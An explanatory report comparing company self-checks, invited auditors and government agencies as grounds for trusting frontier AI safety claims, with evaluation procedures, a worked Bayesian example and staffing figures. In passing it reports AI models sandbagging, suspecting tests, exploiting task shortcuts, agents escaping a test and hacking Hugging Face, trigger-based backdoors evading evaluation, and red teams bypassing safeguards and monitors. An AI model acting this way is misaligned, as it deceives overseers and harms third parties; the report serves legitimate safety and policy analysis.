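# Company self-checks and government evaluation as grounds for trust in frontier AI safety

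## Who checks frontier AI models, and what a check involves

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train them (developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) do most of the testing for dangerous abilities before release. Some also invite outside organisations to examine their models, and several give government agencies early access. Researchers, politicians and the companies disagree about which of these checks give the public good reason to think a model is safe. The disagreement intensified in the United States in September 2026, when six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which they agreed to police themselves and hire auditors.

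There is no agreed definition of a frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits, counts any general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Under that definition, a model can leave the category without changing, because newer models have overtaken it.

Much of the testing concerns a few large dangers. One is that a model could help with cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. Another is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon they could not have made alone. Testers also look for behaviour the developer did not intend, from mistakes such as permanently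 deleting important files to resisting human control. Testing for weapons and cyberattack risks mainly requires measuring what a model can do. Testers who look for unintended behaviour also need to know what the model tends to do, and it may behave well in a test but differently afterwards.

### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests) hold. In 2024, the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, described its own procedure in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The models of that year are obsolete, but the steps are easy to follow, and a test of cyber ability illustrates them.

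The evaluator starts by choosing a risk and describing how it could come about. If the worry is that an inexperienced criminal uses a model to attack a power company, the evaluator writes out the steps from the model's help to the damage and asks where the criminal would fail without that help. Choosing the risk takes judgement. The institute gave priority to risks with the greatest potential for harm and to subjects where a government has special knowledge, so a common but smaller harm could easily go untested. In choosing models, it concentrated on those likely to match or beat the best existing ones, judging roughly by the computing power used to train them, and admitted that this could miss a dangerous system.

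Evaluators then design tasks to stand in for the real harm, which would be dangerous to test. For cyber ability the institute relied heavily on capture-the-flag challenges, in which someone hides a "flag", usually a string of text, on a target computer, and the model has to break in and find it using software tools. A program can score the result because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. For other risks, evaluators write question sets, have experts probe the model by hand (red teaming), or run trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine. These trials come closest to measuring how much a model adds to what people can already do, but they are too slow to run for every risk.

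Choosing the stand-ins also takes judgement. If the imagined criminal is a beginner, the prompts should read like a beginner's. The institute also found that results varied a good deal between areas of cyber work, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the rest. But the time for testing is limited. Automated tests took one to two weeks from start to report, while full expert red teaming could take several weeks, often with a release date approaching. The institute planned to run the quick tests first and the slow ones only if the quick tests found something worrying. That works only if the quick tests rarely miss problems, which the institute listed as an open question.

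The evaluator then has to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. This is probably where an evaluation most easily goes wrong. Evaluators reword the instructions, give the model extra training on similar problems, connect it to tools, or have it check its own work and try again. The number of attempts alone can change the result. If a model solves a challenge one time in five, a single run will usually fail, but ten runs will include at least one success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). A real attacker may well be able to try ten times.

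Evaluators also want a version of the model with its safeguards off, because a refusal is poor evidence of inability and someone may later find a way past it. An evaluator who tunes the instructions on the same tasks that count towards the score will overrate the model, so the institute used separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Evaluators have no way to tell when elicitation is complete. They stop when they run out of time or ideas, so a low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the evaluator failed to draw out its full ability. Brundage and colleagues add that models may become more likely to underperform on purpose as they become more capable.

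A score means little until the evaluator compares it with something. Evaluators therefore give the same tasks to people or to older models. Comparisons with people depend on details such as whether they may use the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard. The more important comparison is with a threshold, a level of ability that should trigger some action, such as stronger safeguards. In 2024 the AI Security Institute was still working out its thresholds. It aimed to say beforehand which results would count as crossing one, and to give partial credit on hard tasks so that it could see when a model was getting close. Where to set a threshold is only partly a technical question, because two honest evaluators could agree on every score but differ in how much risk they would accept.

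When a model crosses a threshold, the developer can add safeguards and test again, limit who may use the model, hold it back, or release it anyway. In the United States that choice belongs to the developer. The Next Web pointed out in May 2026 that the Commerce Department's testing centre (now called CAISI) has no power to block a model. Still, according to Brundage and colleagues, tests by the American and British agencies have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

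Finally, someone decides what to publish. There are good reasons to withhold some details, since a full account of a dangerous test can also serve as instructions for causing harm. Before it received a model, the AI Security Institute wrote down its methods and the general form of the claims it expected to make. It did this largely to save time under pressure, but the practice also makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. Developers publish their own results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Brundage and colleagues found that these often omit details of the methods, and that developers sometimes do not name the outside evaluators they used.

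The institute declined to treat a good result as a certificate of safety, which is unsurprising given how many choices a check involves. It thought the science was too young to give confident assurance that any system was safe.

### How an audit differs

An audit checks a company's safety claims and practices against a stated standard, and testing a model may be only a small part of it. For example, a developer might promise to protect its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and to test every new model before its own staff start using it. An evaluator with access only to the model cannot tell whether the company keeps either promise. To find out, an auditor would inspect the security systems, read internal records and interview employees. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole organisation. Another is that a model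 can do harm inside a company even if the company never releases it.

An audit is only as good as its standard, however, so a company can pass by following a weak safety policy. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust, from relying heavily on what the company provides to being able to rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies will have an external auditor assess whether their internal controls work. That description leaves open how thorough the audit will be, and an auditor could make that assessment without testing any models.

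### Four kinds of checker

The same test can deserve more or less trust depending on who employs the checkers, who chooses them and who can overrule them.

| Checker | Who employs them | Who chooses them | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer's management | Management and, above it, the board |
| A body run by the industry | The body, with money from member companies | The members together | The members together |
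| An invited auditor | An outside organisation | The developer | The developer, which can ignore the findings and may control their publication |
| A public agency | The state | The government, by law or by agreement with the developer | Political superiors; the developer too, where testing is voluntary |

Checks by a developer's own staff or board are self-checks. Industry bodies are the least familiar of the four in AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, has published early advice on good practice, which falls short of inspecting its members. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's models, which brings in assessors from outside the company but still within the industry.

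Invited auditors include METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. Some auditors are embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. The company does not pay them, but they need its consent to get in.

Public agencies, chiefly CAISSI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), do not depend on the companies' goodwill if the law gives them a right of access. CAISSI has no such right, and a developer can withdraw from its agreement at any time. Public agencies also answer to the government. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said that the White House had drawn CAISSI's staff into reporting informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the centre might soften its findings to suit the industry.

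### From the promises of 2023 to the accord of 2026

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) includes a commitment to security testing before release, carried out by the companies and in part by independent experts. It does not name the experts or specify the tests a model would have to pass. Eight more companies signed up that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

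Governments then began to build their own testing bodies. Britain started assembling its team in November 2023. The American body, at first called the US AI Safety Institute, grew out of an executive order of the same year and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Both bodies have since dropped "Safety" from their names.

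In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed testing agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the American centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. In August, the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It did not publish the document or the testing metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

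Reports then emerged of AI systems eluding their makers' control, including hacking incidents, and the White House accord followed on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had signed both the 2023 promises and a testing agreement in May, is not among them. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies already did or had promised some of what the accord contains. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord's measures.

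### What the two sides disagree about

Those who would leave the checking to companies argue that the people who built a model know best how to get the most out of it and where it is likely to fail. The Next Web, though critical of the voluntary system, held that companies will always know more about their models than government evaluators do. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to match the pace of the field. Supporters also worry about slowing useful work. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety.

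The argument against company self-checks is that nobody should assess their own work. A developer that finds a serious danger may have to delay a product while its rivals sell theirs. This can distort the result even if nobody lies. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early, and the tendency of close colleagues to talk themselves out of doubts. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a case where too much self-certification let commercial pressure override safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told the reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. On that view, choosing a better auditor would not be enough.

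Supporters of self-checks are talking about who can find a danger, and critics about who would report it and act on it, so their arguments are largely compatible. The case for leaving the check inside the company is much weaker if its engineers can explain a new model to an independent tester in the weeks before release. The AI Security Institute thought such help essential. It wanted regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers, and their internal results to calibrate against. But an outsider who needs that much help also depends on the company to be candid.

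## When a clean safety report is a reason for trust

In a clean safety report, the checker states that it found no serious danger. Readers outside the company usually can't repeat the tests, so they have to judge the checker instead. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust from trustworthiness, which people often confuse when making such judgments. Trust is an attitude that the public gives or withholds, while trustworthiness is whether a person or institution is in fact competent and candid. Either can exist without the other. O'Neill's examples were the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings, and the parents who refused the MMR vaccine and so risked measles.

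O'Neill called more trust "a stupid aim" in a 2013 talk (*What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*). The better aim is more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. A check on a frontier AI model that reassures everybody may therefore have done no good, and if the model is dangerous, the reassurance does harm. Opinion polls about which checkers people trust can't establish which checkers deserve that trust.

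The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust can also be justified by the good that comes of it. For example, a manager who trusts a new employee may make the employee more reliable. It is hard to see how this would work for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because public confidence doesn't make the model any safer. The entry adds that people may be unable to trust at will, without any evidence.

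O'Neill also pointed out that if someone asks whether you trust schoolteachers, the sensible reply is "To do what?" You might trust a teacher to teach reading but not to drive the school minibus. The same question applies to a clean safety report. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply only to a particular version of a system in particular uses, not to an updated version or to the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. So a report that last month's model couldn't help a beginner attack a power company is weak evidence about this month's model, and no evidence about how the AI company protects its customers' data.

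### What a reader needs from a checker

O'Neill's test of a trustworthy person is whether they are competent, honest and reliable. That is not quite enough for a safety checker, because someone with all these virtues can still be locked out of the building or ignored. A reader needs the checker to have:

- competence, meaning the skill and resources to find a danger;
- access to the models, records and people that would reveal it;
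- candour, meaning that it tells outsiders what it found, including the bad news;
- the power to have its findings acted on.

All four depend on reliability, since a checker that is careful with one model and hurried with the next has less of each. Imagining cases where only one of the four is missing makes it easier to see why each matters.

Suppose a public agency gets every version of a model it asks for, publishes all its results and can stop a release, but lacks competence. Its staff use a simple harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and retries) to test whether the model can carry out a long cyberattack. The model loses track halfway, and the agency honestly reports that it failed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how this can happen. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks when the harness preserved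 the important parts of its earlier work as the task grew longer. An agency also needs enough money to run long tests. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in one of its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

Now suppose the testers are excellent, free to publish and able to stop a release, but have access only to the public version of the model. They report that it refuses most of their dangerous requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) shows how much dangerous knowledge refusals can hide. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar dangerous knowledge, estimated from their 70–75% accuracy on multiple-choice questions mild enough that they hardly ever refused. The researchers treated this estimate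 as a lower bound. But o1 complied with 10–15% of dangerous chemistry requests and GPT-4o with 50%, which makes o1 look much safer.

Even an official auditor may not get the data it needs. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data about an algorithmic system. The agency depended on an outside developer for the data and failed to provide it completely or on time, which impeded the audits. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid evaluation result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information.

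An audit lacks candour if managers decide what to publish, even when the auditor is skilled, has full access to the company and has a contract that obliges managers to fix whatever it finds. The public may well be safer because serious faults are repaired, but a reader learns nothing from the public summary, which would look the same whatever the auditor had found. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, set the scope and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results. Sometimes there may be no report at all. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer promised to share results for models it deployed, but did not commit to alerting anyone if a model reached the level of ability the company itself called critical.

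A company can be candid and still withhold details that would help an attacker, but a company with something else to hide can give the same reason for leaving information out.

Suppose an agency finds a danger and publishes it in full but has no power to make anyone respond, and the developer releases the model anyway. Readers now know not to trust the model, but someone whose hospital is hit by an attacker using it is no better off. O'Neill held that systems of accountability should both give the institution a reason to behave well and give the public evidence. This agency does only the second. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the company document its corrections and that the checker then retest, partly to see whether the fixes broke something else. Unresolved problems would stay on the record.

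### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how finding a danger and disclosing it combine. All the numbers are invented. Let p be the chance, before any check, that a model has a serious danger. Let d be the chance that the checker finds the danger if it is there, which depends on both competence and access. Let h be the chance that the checker discloses what it finds. If there are no false alarms, then by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) the chance of danger after a clean report is:

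p(1 − dh) / (p(1 − dh) + 1 − p)

Suppose there are a thousand models and p is 10%, so 100 of them are dangerous. An expert but conflicted company finds 80 of these (d = 0.8) and discloses half of what it finds (h = 0.5), so it reports 40 as dangerous. The other 60 dangerous models get clean reports, as do all 900 safe ones. Of the 960 models with clean reports, 60, or 6.3%, are therefore dangerous.

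| Checker | d | h | Dangerous models disclosed, out of 100 | Chance of danger after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 10% |
| Expert but conflicted company | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40 | 6.3% |
| Less expert but candid agency | 0.5 | 0.9 | 45 | 5.8% |
| Perfect tester that discloses half its findings | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 | 5.3% |
| The company and the agency, failing independently | – | – | 67 | 3.5% |

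The agency's small lead over the company means little, because the company would be ahead (5.5%) if it disclosed six findings in ten. Whatever the numbers, d and h matter only through their product, which can never be larger than the smaller of the two. Strength in either finding dangers or disclosing them therefore can't make up for weakness in the other. The perfect tester, which finds every danger but discloses only half, leaves a 5.3% chance of danger after a clean report, and so would an agency that published everything but found only half the dangers.

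The conflicted company would make its clean reports far more trustworthy by becoming candid than by becoming more expert. If it kept its expertise and were as candid as the agency (h = 0.9), its clean reports would leave a 3.0% chance of danger. That is lower than the chance left when the company as it is now and the agency both give clean reports, so in this example one checker with both qualities gives more assurance than two that each lack one.

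How much a company's clean report should reassure a reader also depends on how likely they thought danger was before reading it. A reader who put the chance at 1% should lower it to 0.6%, while one who put it at 50% should still be at 37.5%, and both would be reading the report correctly.

Whether the remaining risk is low enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur (2026) gives a rule for this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If releasing a dangerous model is L times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, release makes sense only when the odds of danger are no higher than 1 to L. If L is 10, any of the checks in the table is good enough. If L is 20, only the company and the agency together are. If L is 100, which seems low for a model that might help cause mass deaths, none of the checks is close to good enough, and a single checker would have to find and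 disclose about 91% of dangers.

A d of 0.8 may also be too high when the failure is rare. Kaur calculated how often a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set, would miss a harmful behaviour. If the model misbehaves once in 100 prompts, the test misses it 0.5% of the time. At once in 1,000 prompts, it misses 59% of the time, and at once in 10,000, 95% of the time. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but many test sets contain groups of similar prompts, which makes a miss more likely. A clean result on a test of this size can therefore be good evidence about common failures, but it is nearly worthless as evidence about the rare, catastrophic ones that people worry about most.

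### What another checker adds

The 3.5% in the table assumes that the company and the agency fail independently, so the agency is just as likely to find a danger when the company has missed it. If they instead have the same blind spots, the agency also misses the 20 dangerous models that the company misses, and everything it finds is among the other 80. The chance of danger after two clean reports is then 4.0%. The agency is still well worth having, because it discloses some of the dangers that the company finds but doesn't report.

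A clean report from a government agency is worth much less if the company controls what the agency may publish. If the company can block the agency's report whenever it would have withheld its own findings, two clean reports leave a 5.8% risk, hardly better than the company's report alone. When the company is this secretive, the agency's freedom to publish matters more than its use of independent methods. Independent methods matter slightly more if the company discloses nine in ten of its findings. The risk is then 2.5% if the agency misses the same problems as the company, and 2.2% if it withholds the same findings.

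In practice, checkers overlap. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. They cite a warning from Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva that people with the same friends and the same ideas about AI risk could become a "monoculture". Checkers also share tools. METR, the non-profit tester, has moved its evaluations to Inspect, software that the AI Security Institute built, so a fault in Inspect could affect both organisations' results. OpenAI advises outside evaluators on getting the most out of its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent.

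The British agency's test of GPT-5.5 shows that an evaluator can find a flaw even when it relies on the company's requests and tools. OpenAI supplied the malicious cyber requests, and the agency's red team used OpenAI's Codex to build the harness for the attack. The team found a single attack pattern that got past the model's safeguards on every request it tried. But a test that uses only the company's requests is unlikely to reveal a danger the company never thought of.

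It therefore matters what the outside checker did. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, distinguishes between repeating a developer's tests and applying the assessor's own method. Repetition can reveal coding errors or results that depend on a prompt's exact wording. But if the developer's test measures the wrong thing, an exact repetition will too.

Adding more checkers doesn't help with a blind spot that they all share. If all of them miss the same 20 in every 100 dangerous models, the chance of danger after a clean report can't fall below 2.2%, however many reports there are. Kaur suggests that this could happen if a model works out that it is being tested and adopts a single policy for tests, such as behaving well. All the results would then reflect that policy, so they would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent results.

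### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes no false alarms, but real tests sometimes overstate danger. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. False alarms also make clean reports less informative. If the company in the illustration also raised the alarm over one safe model in five, its clean reports would leave a 7.7% chance of danger instead of 6.3%. Only 18% of its alarms would be right, and people would presumably learn to ignore them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) similarly warns that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

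The formula also takes d as given, but a checker can influence it by choosing which tests to run. A company that would rather not find problems can run tests that are unlikely to find any, then publish every result. With d = 0.2 and perfect candour, its clean reports leave a risk of 8.2%, higher than for any check in the table, even though the reports are accurate. Readers can rarely estimate d from what companies publish. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

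Some models behave differently under test. The safety lab Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. It still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52% of these cases, and in none of the comparison cases, its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test. Its good behaviour there is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

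An unsafe model can pass a safety test without recognising that it is being tested. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers an unsafe model that misbehaves only when a rare trigger appears in its input. Without the trigger, its answers are identical to a safe model's. If the trigger appears in one test prompt in 100,000, a test of 10,000 prompts has only about a one in ten chance of including it. A tester who could inspect the model's training might have a better chance of finding the problem than one who sent more prompts.

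The formula describes what a reader should believe, not how many dangerous models reach the public. The candid agency discloses 45 of 100 dangerous models. If developers release 15 of those anyway, the public faces 70 dangerous models instead of 55, even though the agency's clean reports are just as reliable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found little consensus on how to act on the results of external evaluations.

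The formula can also be unfair to companies, because it counts every undisclosed danger as still present. The conflicted company keeps quiet about 40 dangerous models. If it repaired 20 of them before release, the chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous would be 4.2% instead of 6.3%. Such repairs are plausible, because OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the American and British agencies with concrete improvements to its systems. But readers can't account for repairs that nobody outside the company can see.

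O'Neill advises anyone in this position to make themselves vulnerable to the people whose trust they want. Her example was a shop that takes back socks without question, which would be expensive if the socks were bad. A developer could do something similar by letting an outside tester publish without its permission, or by promising in advance to hold back any model that fails a stated test. Either step would hurt the company badly if its models were less safe than it believed, and very little otherwise.

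## Expertise: the staff, money and knowledge on each side

The case for leaving checks to the companies rests on their expertise in AI. In September 2026, less than two weeks before the accord, a White House official told the news site Axios that the companies have more of it than anyone else. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). The official also complained that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything", which casts some doubt on whether they know what a good check looks like.

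Checking a frontier model and its developer takes several kinds of expertise, which the claim treats as one. Someone has to know how the developer trained the model, how to draw out its abilities, how weapons and attacks work, and how to audit an organisation. The companies are far ahead on training. They are probably behind the state on weapons, and there is no obvious reason to think they lead on auditing.

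### Training

The people who trained a model know more about how it was made than anyone outside the developer, including what data they used, which behaviour they rewarded, and what went wrong along the way.

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the American testing centre in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, compares testing AI to testing chips. A manufacturer that measures a silicon wafer at every step, rather than only at the end of the line, learns which step failed while there is still time to act. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that most evaluation of frontier models is still an end-of-line test. He thinks the centre's founders made a mistake by not placing evaluators inside and alongside the companies, though he says their small, excellent team had neither the money nor the access to do it.

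Taylor's complaint is mostly about access, though, which a company can grant. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, the non-profit tester, use their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also shared private information, such as how their own staff were using the models. So part of the companies' lead is information they could quickly give to a competent outsider.

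Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the UK's AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), which he wrote as he prepared to leave the institute, he says some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at full scale or complete access to the inner workings of the newest models. When he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he cared about was of this kind. He now calls that "a bad take". He thinks people inside the companies easily come to see the work they are best placed to do as the important work, and that "a dose of groupthink" keeps them to a fairly narrow set of strategies.

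Knowing how a model was made also doesn't guarantee knowing what it is doing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Although OpenAI had the most expertise in the model, Taylor notes that Hugging Face had already found and stopped the break-in when OpenAI traced it to one of its own tests five days later. This is one incident, though, and Hugging Face had good reason to watch its own servers.

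The firms that learn most from inside access may also have little reason to share what they learn, as Stein, Gandhi and colleagues point out in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), a comparison of auditing in nine industries. They cite oil companies' research on climate change and the information that financial auditors withheld in the Enron scandal. The public got little benefit from the experts' knowledge in either case.

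### Elicitation

Developers also have an advantage over government evaluators in drawing out a model's abilities. They have usually spent months getting good performance out of it, and they can train special versions for a test. In 2024, the AI Security Institute said it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could.

Outsiders seem to have become much better since then. The institute's red team found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards, as described above. METR's *Updates* lists two similar exercises from 2026. In the first, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. These exercises show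 that one or two skilled people with good access can find vulnerabilities that a large company's staff have missed. Because they tested only monitoring, they don't show that METR can draw out a model's full capabilities.

Computing power is a harder problem, because a long test of a capable model is expensive. METR says it uses access and tokens that the companies provide, so the length of its tests may depend on how much a company is willing to supply. A government can buy its own computers, which helps with research and with testing models that anyone can download. But when a model's weights never leave the developer's machines, a public agency depends on the developer much as METR does.

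The companies' expertise may also be in the wrong kind of testing. Curi reports that parts of today's evaluation systems grew out of efforts to market new models, with scores on coding and mathematics tests. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told her that many evaluations don't measure how often a model introduces vulnerabilities into software, or how much its answers vary with the prompt. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so Syphard has a reason to find fault with the existing ones. Still, measuring a model's abilities is different from looking for harmful behavior, and an engineer who is very good at the first may have had little practice at the second.

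### Weapons and attacks

An evaluator has to know something about attackers to decide whether a model's help would matter to them. The AI Security Institute found that detailed work on the paths to harm often requires highly sensitive information about those paths and the people who might follow them. It thinks only state-backed evaluators can do this work.

A company can hire virologists and professional hackers to judge whether a model's instructions would work. It will have much more trouble finding out whether a particular hostile group has already tried those instructions, where the group got stuck, or what equipment it has. Intelligence agencies may know. This information can change what a test result means, because a model that supplies the one step a group is missing is more dangerous than one that explains ten steps the group has already mastered. Nuclear risks are harder still to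 assess publicly, because a tester needs a security clearance to compare the model's answer with a secret design and can't tell the public how close the answer was.

The British and US governments have both tied their AI testing to their intelligence services. Britain's institute hired the former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that the appointment would strengthen the institute's links with the intelligence services. In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of models' cyber abilities.

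Secret expertise is difficult for anyone else to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the standard and decide which models meet it. No outsider with the relevant technical knowledge is in a position to catch mistakes. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the state.

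Taylor thinks governments overrate secrecy in testing. He points out that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public, and that people trust them partly because outsiders can examine them. Publishing a cryptographic method gives little away because the secret is in the key. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen has no equivalent of a key, and its questions may be useful to an attacker. Taylor's argument is stronger for child safety and tracing AI-made content, two of the subjects where he wants to begin publishing tests, but his list also includes defence against biological threats.

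Anyone who holds sensitive material also needs the skill to protect it. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Auditing

According to Stein and colleagues, audits of a company's governance and security draw on methods that other industries have used for years, and compliance auditors and security professionals carry them out. Knowing how to train a model does little to help an auditor judge whether a company follows its own risk policy, or whether the person who approved a release had the authority to refuse it.

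These audits also need far fewer people than red teaming does. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), the longer version of the study, estimates the staff needed to examine one model under a demanding regime. Documenting a company's quality-management system would take one to three people two to eight weeks, while expert red teaming of the model would take 10 to 100 people one month.

A checker may not need to match the expertise of whoever it checks. Taylor's example is a set of proofs in which an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open mathematical problems. Finding the proofs took one of the most advanced systems in the world, but anyone can download them and have a computer verify them in minutes. If developers could put their safety claims in a form that a computer could verify, it would hardly matter that they knew more than the government. At present they mostly can't, so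 the checker has to know enough to see what a test has left out.

### Money, staff and pay

The public figures are patchy, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Body | Money | Technical staff | Pay | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | $10 million a year (November 2026) | not found | not found | not found |
| UK AISI | £66 million a year (June 2026) | more than 100 (June 2026) | mostly £65,000–£145,000 (August 2026) | priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing (June 2026) |
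| EU AI Office | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| METR | about $71 million in commitments over six months (August 2026) | not found | not found | tokens from developers; amount not found |
| Developers' safety teams | not found | not found | not found | not found |

The American figure comes from the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, which puts it at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, even though most of the companies whose models need testing are American. The British figures for money, staff and computing come from the AI Security Institute's *About* page. The computing belongs to national programmes in which the institute has priority, so the institute can't spend the £1.5 billion as it likes. The EU AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing general-purpose models, receives technical help from METR.

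METR, a non-profit, raised about seven times CAISI's annual budget in half a year, though its donors' commitments may cover several years. In this comparison, the American government has less money to spend on the problem than a charity does, whereas the usual argument about regulation assumes a rich but clumsy public body.

The empty row at the bottom matters a good deal, because the White House official's claim was about the developers. A company may employ a great many people who understand AI, but most of them build products. The fair comparison is with the people whose job is to look for dangers, and with the computing power they get in the weeks before a release. Nobody can infer either from the size of the company. OpenAI, for its part, has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer doesn't regard its own expertise as enough.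 (A cynic might add that a friendly and better-funded tester is also good for business.)

### How many people would a public body need?

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body that examines frontier models itself would need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union. They based this estimate mainly on how many people regulators employ in other risky industries.

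Aviation shows how the calculation works. The researchers estimated that 1,822 people in the relevant divisions of the Federal Aviation Administration inspect and certify, usually by assuming that each division splits its staff evenly between its tasks. They divided that number by the American aviation industry's revenue, which they put at $63 billion, to get about 29 auditors per billion dollars. They estimated that the American AI industry was worth roughly $25 billion in 2024. At aviation's rate, it would need about 720 auditors, which they report as a range of 600–900.

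| Regulated field in the US | Auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Staff if scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 29 | 600–900 |
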